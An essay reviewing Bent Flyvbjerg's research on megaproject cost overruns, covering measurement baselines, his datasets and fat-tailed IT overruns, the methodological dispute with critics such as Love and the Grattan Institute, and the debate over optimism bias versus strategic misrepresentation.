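# Flyvbjerg on megaproject cost overruns: optimism bias or strategic misrepresentation

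## How Flyvbjerg measured cost overruns and what he found

A cost overrun is the amount by which a project's actual cost exceeds its estimated cost. Railways, dams, power stations and computer systems overrun so often that some governments now add a margin to early estimates. Researchers in planning and public finance have argued for decades about how large overruns usually are and what causes them. The best-known figures come from Bent Flyvbjerg, a Danish economic geographer who became the first BT Professor of Major Programme Management at Oxford's Saïd Business School and also took a chair at the IT University of Copenhagen. He and his co-authors argue that projects overrun mainly because the initial estimates were too low, either because planners deceived themselves or because promoters deceived other people.

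### Terms and baseline

In *What You Should Know About Megaprojects, and Why*, Flyvbjerg (2014) described megaprojects as complex ventures that typically cost US$1 billion or more, take many years to build and affect millions of people. He estimated worldwide spending on them at $6–9 trillion a year, about 8 percent of world output. The $1 billion threshold is a convention, and much of his evidence comes from projects that cost far less.

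He measures overrun as a percentage of the estimate:

cost overrun (%) = 100 × (actual cost − estimated cost) ÷ estimated cost

Both costs are construction costs in constant prices, so the overrun excludes general inflation between the estimate and the opening. A railway with an estimate of $1 billion and a final cost of $1.4 billion has an overrun of 40 percent. Some of the later papers instead give the ratio of actual to estimated cost, which is 1.4 for the same railway.

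The size of an overrun depends on which of the planners' estimates is used as the baseline in the formula. Suppose a tunnel is estimated at $100 million when parliament approves it and $130 million when the contractor signs, and it ends up costing $143 million. Its overrun is 43 percent against the first estimate and 10 percent against the second. Flyvbjerg uses the first, the budget at the decision to build, when the responsible body formally approves the project. Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl (2002) explained in *Cost Underestimation in Public Works Projects* that they wanted to know whether the people who approved a project were well informed, and a later estimate could not have informed them.

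One objection is that early estimates are rough and the project that opens may not be the one parliament approved. The Los Angeles Blue Line, a light railway, gained safer level crossings, better pavements and new fences during its development. Flyvbjerg and his co-authors replied that rough estimates should err in both directions, and that promoters often leave out foreseeable safety or environmental work, then add it gradually. In *Five things you should know about cost overrun*, Flyvbjerg, Ansar and colleagues (2018) added that the real commitment to a project often comes well before the formal vote, so the formal baseline tends to understate the overrun. Peter Love and Dominic Ahiaga-Dagbui, two construction researchers, reject both the baseline and the sample.

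Three more terms describe causes of overruns. Optimism bias is an unintended tendency to expect lower costs, shorter schedules or larger benefits than experience warrants. Flyvbjerg also calls it delusion. The planning fallacy is the form of optimism bias in which people forecast a plan from its own details and ignore how similar plans turned out. In strategic misrepresentation, promoters deliberately understate costs or overstate benefits to get a project approved. Flyvbjerg calls this deception, and sometimes lying. It differs from optimism bias in intention, which cost data do not record.

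### The 2002 study

Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl spent four years assembling their sample. Final costs are hard to find because public accounts rarely follow one project across ten budget years and private owners keep their figures from competitors. The researchers found cost data for 343 transport projects and excluded 85. They could not establish that the figures for 27 were sound, they had no reliable price indices for 12 that opened before 1915, and the recorded overruns for 46 dated from before construction had finished.

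That left 258 projects in 20 countries, worth about US$90 billion in 1995 prices and completed between 1927 and 1998. Flyvbjerg and his colleagues collected primary data for only 37, in Denmark, France, Germany, Sweden and the UK. Data for the rest came from other researchers and public auditors. Most of the projects were not megaprojects. Costs ranged from $1.5 million, for a stretch of road, to $8.5 billion, and averaged $349 million.

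Actual cost exceeded the estimate in 86 percent of the projects, and the mean overrun was 28 percent.

| Project type | Projects | Mean overrun (%) | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rail | 58 | 44.7 | 38.4 |
| Bridges and tunnels | 33 | 33.8 | 62.4 |
| Roads | 167 | 20.4 | 29.9 |
| All | 258 | 27.6 | 38.7 |

The standard deviations in the last column matter as much as the means. They measure how widely individual projects scatter around their average, and for bridges and tunnels the scatter is nearly twice the average. Someone planning a bridge can learn from these figures that its cost estimate is probably too low, but very little about how low. The 28 percent average overrun also depends on the mix of project types. Roads make up almost two thirds of the sample and pull the average down, and the authors wrote that pooling the three types is, strictly, not appropriate.

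Flyvbjerg and his coauthors also compared regions and periods. Rail projects overran by an average of 34 percent in Europe and 41 percent in North America, a difference that could easily be chance. The 16 rail projects elsewhere, in developing countries and Japan, averaged 65 percent. They found no improvement over seventy years and concluded that the profession had not learned. That conclusion is a little strong, because they knew the year of decision for only 111 projects, and a test on data this scattered could miss a modest trend. They also concluded that lying explained the pattern better than error did, but that claim needs a different kind of evidence.

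In a companion paper, *What Causes Cost Overrun in Transport Infrastructure Projects?* (2004), Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl examined the 101 projects known to have taken less than 13 years from approval to opening. Each additional year was associated with an overrun 4.64 percentage points higher. Duration accounted for only about 12 percent of the variation in overruns, and the association does not show that delay itself adds cost, because a project in trouble tends to both take longer and cost more. Larger bridges and tunnels had larger percentage overruns, but Flyvbjerg and his colleagues detected no such effect for roads or railways.

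### *Megaprojects and Risk*

In 2003 Flyvbjerg published *Megaprojects and Risk* with Nils Bruzelius and Werner Rothengatter. The book discussed the averages alongside three crossings in northern Europe: the Channel Tunnel, the Great Belt link within Denmark, and the Øresund link between Denmark and Sweden.

When Eurotunnel, the Channel Tunnel's private owner, sold shares in 1987, it told investors in its prospectus that 10 percent was a reasonable allowance for unforeseen construction costs. Construction went 80 percent over budget in real terms, financing costs went 140 percent over, and revenue came to about half the forecast. The 10 percent would have been fair if nothing had gone wrong with the geology, the contracts, the safety rules or the schedule. The World Bank called this kind of estimating the "EGAP-principle", for "everything goes according to plan". Debt made matters worse,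 because interest accumulates on what a project has borrowed while delays postpone its income. Both the Channel Tunnel and the Great Belt rail link had to reorganise their finances.

The book argues that promoters seldom lose anything when their low estimates prove wrong, while taxpayers or shareholders do. Flyvbjerg and his co-authors proposed four instruments of accountability. They wanted open planning, and they wanted governments to specify what a project must achieve before choosing a design. They also wanted the rules for building and running it set in advance, and private risk capital in the financing, even for public projects, because investors who could lose their own money have a reason to check the forecast. The Channel Tunnel raises doubts about that last remedy, since private investors financed it and still accepted the optimistic estimate. The 2004 paper, which used a wider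 sample, concluded more cautiously that the type of accountability seemed to matter more than whether the owner was public or private.

### From 258 projects to 16,000

Flyvbjerg and various co-authors kept adding projects to the dataset. It had 806 by 2012, all in transport, and 2,062 of several kinds by the time of *The Principle of the Malevolent Hiding Hand* (2015). *The Cost-Benefit Fallacy* (Flyvbjerg and Bester, 2021) gives the fullest account of the larger set, which covers eight types of public investment in 104 countries between 1927 and 2013.

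Of the 2,062 investments, 1,603 have data on cost overrun, 786 have data on benefits, and 327 have both. The mean cost overrun across the 1,603 was 39 percent, with roads at 24 percent and rail at 40 percent. The mean for dams was far higher, but it is given as 85 percent in the text and 96 percent in the table. Only the 96 percent figure is consistent with the table's totals. The 243 dams also account for nearly all of the apparent increase in overruns since 2002. Without them, the mean falls to about 29 percent, almost the same as in the first study.

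The data on benefits are scarcer and more mixed. Railways carried on average 34 percent fewer passengers than forecast, while road traffic came within 4 percent of the forecast. Flyvbjerg and Bester found that for 80 percent of investments, unexpected benefits did not make up for unexpected cost. One exception is the road bridge of the Great Belt link, which ran 45 percent over budget, but its benefits exceeded the forecast by 90 percent and it made money.

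By 2023, when Flyvbjerg and the journalist Dan Gardner published *How Big Things Get Done*, the database held more than 16,000 projects from 136 countries and over 20 fields, according to *Why do large projects go over budget?* in strategy+business. Nearly 48 percent of big projects met their budget, 8.5 percent met both budget and schedule, and 0.5 percent met both and also delivered the expected benefits, according to Flyvbjerg and Gardner's summary on the Next Big Idea Club's site. The Economist's *Why do big projects go wrong* (2023) also gives the 8.5 and 0.5 percent figures.

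Almost half of these projects came in on budget, against 14 percent in the 2002 study. The difference probably reflects a broader database rather than progress, since the data now cover many kinds of project besides transport, including information technology, where hitting the budget is common. Penguin Random House describes the findings less carefully on its page for *How Big Things Get Done*, where it says that 92 percent of "megaprojects" run over budget, over schedule or both. That figure is 100 percent minus the 8.5 percent that met both targets, rounded up, but the authors' summary refers only to big projects.

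Cost overruns vary widely by project type. Lewis Lin's *The sobering reality of project cost overruns* lists the book's highest mean overruns as 238 percent for nuclear waste storage, 157 percent for the Olympic Games and 120 percent for nuclear power. Wind power averages 13 percent and solar power 1 percent. Flyvbjerg attributes much of this difference to modularity. A solar farm repeats the same panel many times, so builders can practise, whereas each nuclear plant or dam is largely its own design. *How big energy projects get done* notes that the averages cover only finished projects, so they exclude any plant that is years late and still under construction.

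These seem to be the latest figures Flyvbjerg has published from the database. pv magazine's *Nuclear power carries highest investment risk, solar shows lowest* (2025) reports that a separate study of energy projects, published in *Energy Research & Social Science* in 2025, found a similar ranking, with nuclear power the riskiest investment and solar the safest. Air Quality News put the average nuclear overrun at $1.56 billion, which roughly doubled the original budget.

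### The iron law

Flyvbjerg summarizes these findings in what he calls the iron law of megaprojects. In the 2014 article it reads "Over budget, over time, over and over again." In his introduction to *The Oxford Handbook of Megaproject Management* (2017), he added benefit shortfalls: "Over budget, over time, under benefits, over and over again."

The 2014 version of the law reasoned that if one megaproject in ten meets its budget, one in ten its schedule and one in ten its promised benefits, then about one in a thousand meets all three. This calculation treats the three outcomes as independent, which they are not, since late projects also tend to be expensive. It also starts from a much lower share of projects on budget than the book reports. Of every thousand projects in the 2023 database, about 480 met their budget, 85 of those were also on time, and 5 of those also delivered their benefits.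 Success on all three counts is still very rare, but now because most of the projects that met their budget finished late. *A Hetero-functional Graph Theory Perspective of Engineering Management of Mega-Projects* (2025) combines the two versions, stating the law as a failure rate of 99.5 percent but supporting it with the one-in-ten calculation, which would give 99.9.

The pattern of overruns has exceptions. Flyvbjerg himself names the Guggenheim Museum in Bilbao and the Paris–Lyon high-speed railway as projects that kept to their budgets.

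### Fat tails

A distribution has a fat tail when extreme values are far more common than in a normal, bell-shaped distribution. Information technology is the clearest example in this research. For *The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns* (2022), Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues collected data on 5,392 IT projects completed between 2002 and 2014, about half from firms and half from US government agencies. They had both estimated and actual costs for 4,677 of these projects.

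The mean ratio of actual to estimated cost was 1.8, an overrun of 80 percent. The median was 1.0, so the middle project came in on budget, and underruns were about as frequent as overruns. A small number of very large overruns accounts for the whole difference between the mean and the median. The largest was on a minor job to customise workflow software, which was budgeted at $1,500 and cost $425,000, some 280 times as much. That job alone adds about six percentage points to the mean of 4,677 projects, because it is weighted the same as a system costing hundreds of millions.

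For projects that at least doubled their budgets, the authors fitted a power law. If *x* is the ratio of actual to estimated cost, the density is

p(x) = 0.65 × (x/2)^−2.3, for x > 2

A project that has doubled its budget therefore has a chance of (x/2)^−1.3 of going past any higher multiple *x*. About one in eight of these projects passes ten times its budget, and one in twenty passes twenty times. A normal distribution would make such cases extremely rare. With an exponent between 2 and 3, the mean exists but the variance is infinite, so the standard deviation of a sample does not converge as the sample grows. In part of the far tail, the authors estimated an exponent below 2, where the mean does not exist either. They concluded that IT projects have no average overrun, but this claim rests on relatively few extreme projects. Even if the mean exists, a manager who adds 80 percent to every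 IT budget will set aside far too much for the typical project and far too little for one that goes badly wrong. The authors recommend looking at medians and quartiles. Reference class forecasting, the correction method that Flyvbjerg advocates, uses the whole distribution of past outcomes.

They suggest that the tail is so fat because problems cascade, with a fault in one component forcing changes in every component that depends on it. They simulated 5,000 projects of 300 components each and got a tail of similar shape. But they had linked one component to 75 others and allowed the first overrun to reach 280 times the planned cost, so the match shows only that cascades could produce such a tail. They acknowledge that they did not test the mechanism on real projects.

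Cost overruns outside IT have heavy tails too. Kurtosis, a measure of how heavy the tails of a distribution are, is 3 for a normal distribution; Flyvbjerg and Bester found 724 for cost overruns in their public investments. The standard deviations from 2002 also call for some caution, because Flyvbjerg and his colleagues treated overruns as roughly normal while noting that the upper tails looked large. The mean misleads more in some fields than in others. For the 128 pressurised-water reactors in the National Infrastructure Commission's *Technical annex OGP nuclear power reference classes*, the mean overrun is 95 percent, about twice the median, but even the median is 47 percent, and 97 percent of the reactors went over budget.

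## The dispute over Flyvbjerg's data

In *Debunking fake news in a post-truth era* (2018), Peter Love and Dominic Ahiaga-Dagbui rejected almost every step of the 2002 study, including its method and analysis, and likened its conclusions to fake news. TransportXtra's *Academics clash on causes of transport cost overruns* called the critique "excoriating" before the journal had printed it. Flyvbjerg and 13 co-authors replied in the same journal later that year. They complained that the critics had used the word "myth" 15 times and compared them to Machiavelli, and they accused the critics of 14 statistical errors. Part of the dispute is about causes, including whether "error or lie" is a false choice, but much of it is about whether the overruns are as large and as common as Flyvbjerg reported.

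### The baseline

Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui argue that overruns should be measured from the price at contract award, and that measuring from the budget at the decision to build inflates them. For the hypothetical tunnel described earlier, their method would give an overrun of 10 percent instead of 43, because it leaves out the 30 percent increase before the contract.

That early increase can greatly change the measured overrun. Terrill, Emslie and Moran (2020), in *The rise of megaprojects*, a report for the Australian think tank the Grattan Institute, describe a light railway in Sydney for which the state government budgeted A$1.6 billion in 2013. The estimate had risen to A$2.1 billion when the government signed the contract in December 2014, and the line eventually cost about A$3.1 billion. Unadjusted for inflation, the overrun is 94 percent from the budget and 48 percent from the contract.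 A study that starts at contract award would leave out the earlier increase, most of which came from mispricing and omissions in the business case.

Studies that measure from contract award usually find modest overruns. Love's own 2012 study of 58 Australian road and rail projects found an average of 12 percent. *Cost overruns in Australian Transport Infrastructure Projects* (Terrill, Coates and Danks, 2016) found that costs rose after contract award by 9 percent of the original estimate across 542 completed projects, and by 20 percent across 51 larger ones. Those increases are roughly 8 and 15 percent of the contract price, which was already above the original estimate.

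Flyvbjerg and colleagues replied that contract award is the right baseline for judging contractors, but not for judging whether the people who approved a project were well informed, which was their question. This refutes the charge that the earlier baseline is a mistake.

The critics observed that no international standard fixes how detailed an estimate must be when a government decides to build, and Flyvbjerg's team agreed. One government may approve a sketch and another a nearly finished design, so some of the difference between their overruns will reflect when they decide rather than how well they forecast. Flyvbjerg's team also denied having presented the decision to build as a general standard, although in 2002 Flyvbjerg and colleagues had called it "the international standard for measuring inaccuracy of cost estimates".

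### Sample size and selection

According to Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui, a representative sample needed 383 projects, 125 more than Flyvbjerg had. Their number is almost exactly what a textbook formula gives for estimating a percentage to within 5 points, with 95 percent confidence, from a random sample:

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) ÷ e²

Here *p* is the true proportion and *e* the margin of error. With *e* at 0.05 and *p* at 0.5, the most demanding case, *n* is 384. But the share of projects over budget was 86 percent, and a proportion that far from one half needs fewer cases. For 258 projects the margin is

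e = 1.96 × √(0.86 × 0.14 ÷ 258) ≈ 0.042

If the 258 projects were a random sample, the true share of projects with cost overruns would probably lie between 82 and 90 percent. Another 125 projects would have reduced the margin of error from 4.2 points to 3.5.

Flyvbjerg and colleagues correctly argued that the size of the population hardly matters once it is much larger than the sample. An opinion poll needs as many respondents in Iceland as in the United States. They also wrote that any sample size will do once a result is statistically significant, but this holds only for the particular result tested. The 2002 data leave little doubt that overruns outnumber underruns in projects like those sampled. The evidence on bridges and tunnels is much weaker. With 33 projects and a standard deviation of 62 percentage points, the average overrun could be anywhere from about 12 to 56 percent.

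These calculations assume that projects were selected at random, but Flyvbjerg's team took every project for which it could find cost data that it trusted. In 2002 Flyvbjerg and colleagues conceded that the sample was probably unrepresentative, but argued that it was likely to understate overruns. Projects with good records may be well run in other respects, and the records may help managers to control costs. Managers of disastrous projects have a motive to withhold their figures, and those who release figures can choose the most flattering estimate and final cost.

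These are sensible conjectures, but selection can also work the other way, because auditors and academics are drawn to projects that went wrong. Flyvbjerg's team relied heavily on both, and its listed sources include Peter Hall's book *Great Planning Disasters*.

In the 2002 paper's one empirical check, road projects examined by Sweden's auditor general, where selective reporting did not seem to be a problem, had significantly higher overruns than the roads in the sample as a whole. But Swedish roads may differ from other roads for reasons unrelated to selective reporting, and the auditor's report in the paper's reference list covers only 15 large road and rail projects. Terrill and colleagues cite two studies that found lower overruns. One found overruns of just 5.5 percent on Swedish roads, and the other extended Flyvbjerg's Dutch data, kept his method and found an average of 16.5 percent.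 Neither study proves that 28 percent is too high for the world as a whole, but there is very little evidence for the claim that it is probably too low.

### Countries, decades and borrowed data

Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui called it "nonsensical" to compare projects built under different technologies, funding systems, laws and environmental rules. They also objected that converting currencies ignores differences in purchasing power. Flyvbjerg and colleagues pointed out that the currency objection fails because an overrun is expressed as a percentage, so the currency cancels out.

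The wider objection, that the findings may not hold everywhere, has more force. Of the 258 projects, 143 are European roads, and only 16 lie outside Europe and North America, all of them railways. This is thin support for the 2002 paper's conclusion that underestimation appears to be "a global phenomenon". National averages also differ widely. Terrill and colleagues cite Canadian overruns of 5 percent for roads and 14 percent for rail. In their own Australian data, among projects that went over budget, roads overran by more than railways, the reverse of Flyvbjerg's ranking.

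Flyvbjerg's team answered that researchers can use a proper statistical model to try to explain such differences, and the team did study them in later papers. Even so, a planner in Canada or Australia would do better with a decent national dataset than with the pooled average. Mixing decades is probably less harmful, because it would distort the average only if overruns had changed over time, and the limited data in the 2002 study showed no sign of this.

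Flyvbjerg's team had collected primary data for only about one project in seven, and the critics said it had therefore "piggy-backed" on other researchers and relied too much on secondary sources. The team replied that combining other people's studies is meta-analysis, a standard method, and that it typically had access to the underlying datasets and rejected data it considered unreliable. The critics also accused the team of cherry-picking. The team answered that it had included all projects with valid and reliable data, and that the critics had not identified any breach of that rule.

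Pooling data from earlier studies is legitimate, but it leaves a lot to the researchers' judgement. One of the 12 publications that supplied data for the 2002 sample is a 1973 study by Merewitz. In a note to the 2002 paper, Flyvbjerg's team faults Merewitz for not correcting costs for inflation. The team presumably made the correction itself, since it converted all costs to 1995 prices, but outsiders would need the project-level figures to confirm this.

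The critics wrote that such data should ideally be public. Flyvbjerg's team agreed in principle, but said that sources often insist on non-disclosure agreements. That is a fair reason to withhold a private company's accounts, but a weaker one for withholding figures from published studies and public audits, on which the 2002 sample largely depends. The 2023 database of more than 16,000 projects poses the same problem on a larger scale. Flyvbjerg and Gardner's book gives average overruns by project type, but readers cannot tell from these averages which baseline each project had or which cases the researchers left out.

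### Nine out of ten

Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui dismissed the claim that nine out of ten transport projects go over budget as a "factoid" and a "canard". They countered it by quoting the Grattan Institute's finding that most Australian projects come in close to their announced costs.

Terrill and colleagues began with 836 publicly funded road and rail projects worth more than A$20 million each, drawn from a database that the consultancy Deloitte Access Economics compiles from budgets, announcements and media reports. Governments completed 542 of them between 2001 and 2015 and dropped the other 294. Only 34 percent of the completed projects went over budget, and the 18 percent that exceeded their first estimate by more than half accounted for 90 percent of the total excess. The later Grattan report, which covers projects completed up to 2020, found a similar pattern, in which 14 percent of projects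 accounted for 80 percent of the excess.

To check the database, the institute's researchers also collected figures by hand for 51 projects worth more than A$100 million each. These figures look much closer to Flyvbjerg's.

| Projects | Baseline | Number | Over budget (%) | Mean overrun (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 countries, 2002 study | Decision to build | 258 | 86 | 28 |
| Australia, Love's 2012 study | Contract award | 58 | 95 | 12 |
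| Australia, Grattan's main dataset | First published cost | 542 | 34 | 24 |
| Australia, Grattan's hand-collected data | First funding commitment | 51 | 65 | 52 |

Project size explains some of the gap between 34 and 86 percent. The Conversation (2020) reported that almost half of the Australian projects with an initial price above A$1 billion overran, by 30 percent. But that share is lower than the 65 percent that overran in the hand-collected data, which include much smaller projects. The way researchers gathered the figures therefore seems to matter at least as much as project size.

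Flyvbjerg and colleagues argued mainly that the Grattan researchers assumed no early overrun where early costs were missing, and counted projects as on budget where they found no public evidence of an overrun. Terrill and colleagues acknowledge that the main dataset has costs from before the contract for only 57 percent of projects, and report that costs rose by an average of 15 percent in that period. If that average includes a zero for every project without early data, costs rose by about 26 percent in the projects that had them, which is not far from the 32 percent in the hand-collected set.

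Flyvbjerg's team also objected that Grattan had discarded 56 outliers. Grattan dropped any project with an overrun above 520 percent, the highest in the hand-collected set, or an underrun of more than 50 percent. If all 56 were real overruns above 520 percent, restoring them would raise the mean overrun from 24 percent to at least 70 percent, but the frequency of overruns would reach only about 40 percent. Some of the 56 are probably recording errors, since the institute's researchers warned that individual entries in the database could be wrong.

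Each side misread the other's baseline. Terrill and colleagues wrote, incorrectly, that Flyvbjerg's estimates cover cost growth after contract award. Flyvbjerg's team wrote that Grattan's main measure starts after contract award, but the 24 percent figure is measured from the first published cost, and 15 of those 24 percentage points arose before the contract. The formal budget commitment is the closest match to Flyvbjerg's baseline, the decision to build. Measured from that commitment, the average overrun is roughly 14 percent in Grattan's main dataset and 43 percent in the hand-collected one. Flyvbjerg's 28 percent falls between the two.

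Measuring from a later baseline also reduces the number of overruns. Terrill, Emslie and Fox (2021) found in *Megabang for megabucks* that about 25 percent of Australian projects cost more than the government expected when construction began. In Love's 2012 study, however, 55 of 58 projects (95 percent) overran, even though Love measured from contract award. Flyvbjerg's team used this result to support its case, and it weakens Love's claim that Flyvbjerg's figure of 86 percent is a canard.

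The claim that nine out of ten projects exceed their budgets is accurate for the 2002 sample but too strong for transport projects in general. The Australian evidence suggests that the true share depends heavily on size, country and record-keeping. The claim also does not hold for large projects of every kind, since nearly half of those in Flyvbjerg's 2023 database met their budgets.

### The 2019 exchange and the Hong Kong data

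The argument resumed in 2019, when Lavagnon Ika, a management scholar at the University of Ottawa, joined the critics. Love, Ika and Ahiaga-Dagbui (2019) argued in *On de-bunking ‘fake news’ in a post truth era* that the evidence for the planning fallacy rested on "methodological artifacts". Flyvbjerg, Ansar and colleagues (2019) replied in *On de-bunking “Fake News” in the post-truth era* that the critics had quietly corrected one of their 14 statistical errors and ignored the other 13. The accepted manuscript of the 2018 critique had recommended expressing the uncertainty of a cost estimate as a relative standard deviation. Flyvbjerg objected in the magazine *Local Transport Today* that standard deviations mislead when a distribution has a fat tail, and the phrase was gone from the published version.

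Some of the 14 are plain mistakes. The critics disputed Flyvbjerg's claim to have the largest sample of its kind by citing a study of Utah highways as having 817 projects, when its sample was 106. Others are disagreements about which studies are comparable. The point about standard deviations also counts against the 2002 study, since the 2019 reply itself warns that data on cost overruns typically violate the assumptions of standard techniques. The finding that overruns outnumber underruns is safe because the test behind it only counts cases, but the comparisons between project types are less secure.

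The two sides also argued about the "Hiding Hand", the economist Albert Hirschman's idea that underestimating a project's difficulties can be useful, because people start the project and then find solutions. Ika had tested the idea on 161 projects and disagreed with Flyvbjerg's verdict. Flyvbjerg and colleagues objected that Ika's data were supervisors' recollections of performance on a seven-point scale, with 1 to 3 counted as failure and 4 to 7 as success, so random answers would produce 57 percent successes. The objection is reasonable, but such ratings could not show how large cost overruns are in any case. Ika continued the argument with Pinto in *The Rise and Fall of the Planning Fallacy* (2025), which traces the theory to a belief that bias outweighs error.

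In 2018 Flyvbjerg's team complained that the critics had no dataset with different results, and the following year the critics produced one. For *The cost performance of transportation projects*, Love, Sing and colleagues (2019) obtained a Hong Kong public authority's records for transport projects worth about US$14 billion, including approved budgets, contract sums and final accounts. They found that 47 percent of the projects deviated from the approved budget, and that the budgets included both overestimates and underestimates. Read literally, this means fewer than half can have overrun, against 86 percent in the 2002 study, and the approved budget is close to Flyvbjerg's own baseline. This challenges his figures more directly than anything in the 2018 critique. But the data come from one authority in one city, and a project can finish within its approved budget because the budget contained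 a generous reserve.

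## Whether optimism, deception or selection explains the overruns

Flyvbjerg's 2002 study was subtitled "Error or Lie?", and he and his co-authors concluded that lying was the better explanation for the overruns. They had not questioned any forecasters themselves, and argued mainly by elimination from the pattern of the overruns. Much of the later dispute about causes is over whether that pattern can support their conclusion.

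### The 2002 argument

Flyvbjerg and colleagues first considered honest technical error as an explanation, including poor data, crude methods and the difficulty of predicting ten years ahead. They reasoned that such errors should make estimates too high about as often as too low. Yet 86 percent of the projects had overrun. If overruns and underruns were equally likely, a split this uneven would occur in fewer than one sample in a thousand (p < 0.001). They also reasoned that honest forecasters should improve with experience and better data, but found no significant trend in overruns by year of decision (p = 0.22) or, for a larger group of 246 projects, by year of completion (p = 0.28).

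Optimism bias would explain why estimates err mostly on the low side, but Flyvbjerg and his co-authors rejected it as a primary cause because accuracy had not improved. They expected forecasters to learn from their mistakes, and did not find it credible that a whole profession had stayed too hopeful for 70 years. That left economic and political motives, both of which make the low estimate deliberate. Engineers and contractors earn money when a project goes ahead. American cities compete for limited federal transit grants, so a city that submits an honest estimate may lose to one that does not. Some forecasters say they keep estimates low in the public interest, because a tight budget stops contractors from wasting money. Flyvbjerg's team replied that a falsely low estimate can get a bad project built in place of a better one.

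Flyvbjerg and his co-authors wrote that they had not conclusively proved lying was the main cause, and that proof would require asking a large number of forecasters and promoters about their intentions. In the abstract, they stated more bluntly that underestimation "cannot be explained by error".

The first step of the argument fails because honest errors can be lopsided. A tunnel can easily cost three times its estimate, but the savings can hardly exceed the estimate itself. A planner who gives the most likely cost, with no allowance for rare disasters, will therefore be too low on average. Eliasson (2024), in *Cost overruns of infrastructure projects*, found something like this when he followed 292 Swedish road and rail investments through successive national plans. Between a project's first appearance in a plan and its readiness for construction, the estimate rose by almost 60 percent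 on average, yet the most common change was close to zero. Half the projects rose by 20 percent or less, and a minority with enormous increases pulled up the mean. Eliasson suggests that the early estimates reflected typical costs rather than average ones. That is not lying, though Flyvbjerg's team could fairly call it bad budgeting, since the team held that forecasters can and should allow for risks they cannot identify individually.

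The second step is weaker still. The test could have missed a modest improvement in accuracy, and even if accuracy did not improve, optimism could still explain the overruns. When Flyvbjerg made the argument against the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and his co-author Dan Lovallo in the *Harvard Business Review* in 2003, they replied that he was assuming experts learn from their own and other people's mistakes, an assumption open to challenge on several grounds.

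In *From Nobel Prize to Project Management*, Flyvbjerg (2006) retells a good example from Kahneman's own experience. A team writing a school curriculum in Israel guessed that it would finish in 18 to 30 months. One member, an expert in curriculum development, then recalled that about 40 percent of similar teams had given up, and he could think of none that had finished in under seven years. He had known this all along but had not thought to use it when he made his own optimistic guess. The team carried on regardless and took eight years. Railway forecasters have a further handicap, since many will have moved on by the time the line opens.

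The argument from learning also counts against deception. If 70 years was long enough for forecasters to learn from their errors, parliaments and treasuries also had time to stop believing them. Flyvbjerg's team suggested that promoters had learned that underestimating costs benefits them, but it does so only while somebody keeps approving projects because of the estimates. Perhaps the people who approve the projects want them too, in which case it is less clear whom the promoters are deceiving.

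### Evidence of intent

Direct evidence that forecasters lie comes mostly from Martin Wachs, a planning scholar who interviewed public officials, consultants and planners about transit projects in the United States in the 1980s. In case after case, planners, engineers and economists told Wachs that they had "cooked" forecasts to satisfy their superiors, whether or not they could justify the numbers technically. One planner admitted to repeatedly lowering a project's estimated costs and raising its expected ridership because a local elected official wanted the project built.

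These admissions are better evidence of intent than any number of overruns, because people rarely confess to professional misconduct that did not happen. They do not show how common the misconduct is. Wachs acknowledged that most of his evidence was circumstantial, but still supposed that the practice was "nearly universal". In 2002 Flyvbjerg and his co-authors knew of no other study that had got the people involved to talk, and they wrote that their 258 projects supported Wachs's claim. That support is weak, because the projects show only that low estimates are widespread, which would also be true if most forecasters were sincere.

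Flyvbjerg (2021), in *Top-Ten Behavioral Biases in Project Management*, adds two admissions. A senior consultant recalled asking an engineer why the estimates were always too low. The engineer replied that "if we gave the true expected outcome costs nothing would be built". The French architect Jean Nouvel said that in three out of four cases a French building's initial budget has no technical basis, but is the sum that politicians could get accepted, and that the real price comes later. The engineer's remark is anonymous and second-hand, and Nouvel, who is known for expensive buildings, has his own reasons to blame politicians. Still, both describe the same practice as Wachs's planners, in other countries or other trades.

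### Flyvbjerg's change of view

The 2003 exchange moved Flyvbjerg's view partway towards Kahneman's. Flyvbjerg had argued in it that optimism could explain bad forecasts mainly where political pressure was insignificant, and that the rest should be called "deliberate deception". The two men later discussed the question in private, and Flyvbjerg arranged for Kahneman to interview officials who planned infrastructure around New York. They agreed that both optimism and deception cause bad forecasts.

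By 2006 Flyvbjerg was calling the explanations complementary. He argued that optimism bias is the main explanation where political and organisational pressure is low, and that strategic misrepresentation becomes the main one as pressure rises. His diagram of this relationship is schematic and plots no data. In *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (2009), he developed the idea into a joint model with Garbuio and Lovallo, one of whom had been an opponent in 2003. They treated deception as a principal-agent problem, in which somebody acts on another's behalf but has different interests and usually better information. In their view, financial and other incentives can reduce deception, while optimism calls for a different forecasting method.

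The 2021 article still treats both as causes of overruns but ranks strategic misrepresentation first among ten biases, ahead of optimism bias. Flyvbjerg criticises behavioural economists for studying people in laboratories, where little is at stake and nobody is competing for a budget, and then attributing every bad decision to psychology. He proposes that bias is mainly cognitive in small projects and mainly political in big ones.

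The complaint about laboratory experiments is fair, but the ranking rests on judgement, and the pressure model is hard to test. Nobody has measured the pressure on each of Flyvbjerg's projects. Size is a rough substitute, and the results for it are mixed. His 2004 paper found that percentage overruns grew with size for bridges and tunnels but not for roads or railways. The 2021 article also cites experiments in which powerful people were more prone to some cognitive biases and more optimistic about risk. If that is right, a minister's pet project could overrun badly because the minister sincerely believes in it. A link between pressure and overruns would then be consistent with sincere optimism as well as deception.

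### Scope change and the choice between error and lie

Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui regard "error or lie" as a false choice, because projects often change for good reasons between the first estimate and the opening. Locatelli (2018), in *Why are Megaprojects, Including Nuclear Power Plants, Delivered Overbudget and Late?*, uses Love's terms to contrast "evolution theorists", who attribute overruns to changes in scope, with "psycho strategists", led by Flyvbjerg, who attribute them to a mixture of psychology and deceit. Love does not deny that bias exists, but he argues that optimism and misrepresentation cannot explain overruns on their own, and that researchers should study how causes interact instead of testing them one by one.

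Flyvbjerg's team had already answered in 2002 that promoters add foreseeable work gradually, a practice it called "salami tactics". A change of scope would then be part of the deception. This surely happens, but the team inferred that it was a main mechanism from research, including Wachs's, that had already found deception. The answer will therefore not persuade anyone who doubts how far that research generalises. To settle the matter, researchers would have to cost each change separately and ask whether planners could have foreseen it. Eliasson reports that Swedish planning documents at best list what planners have added or removed and rarely, if ever, give the cost.

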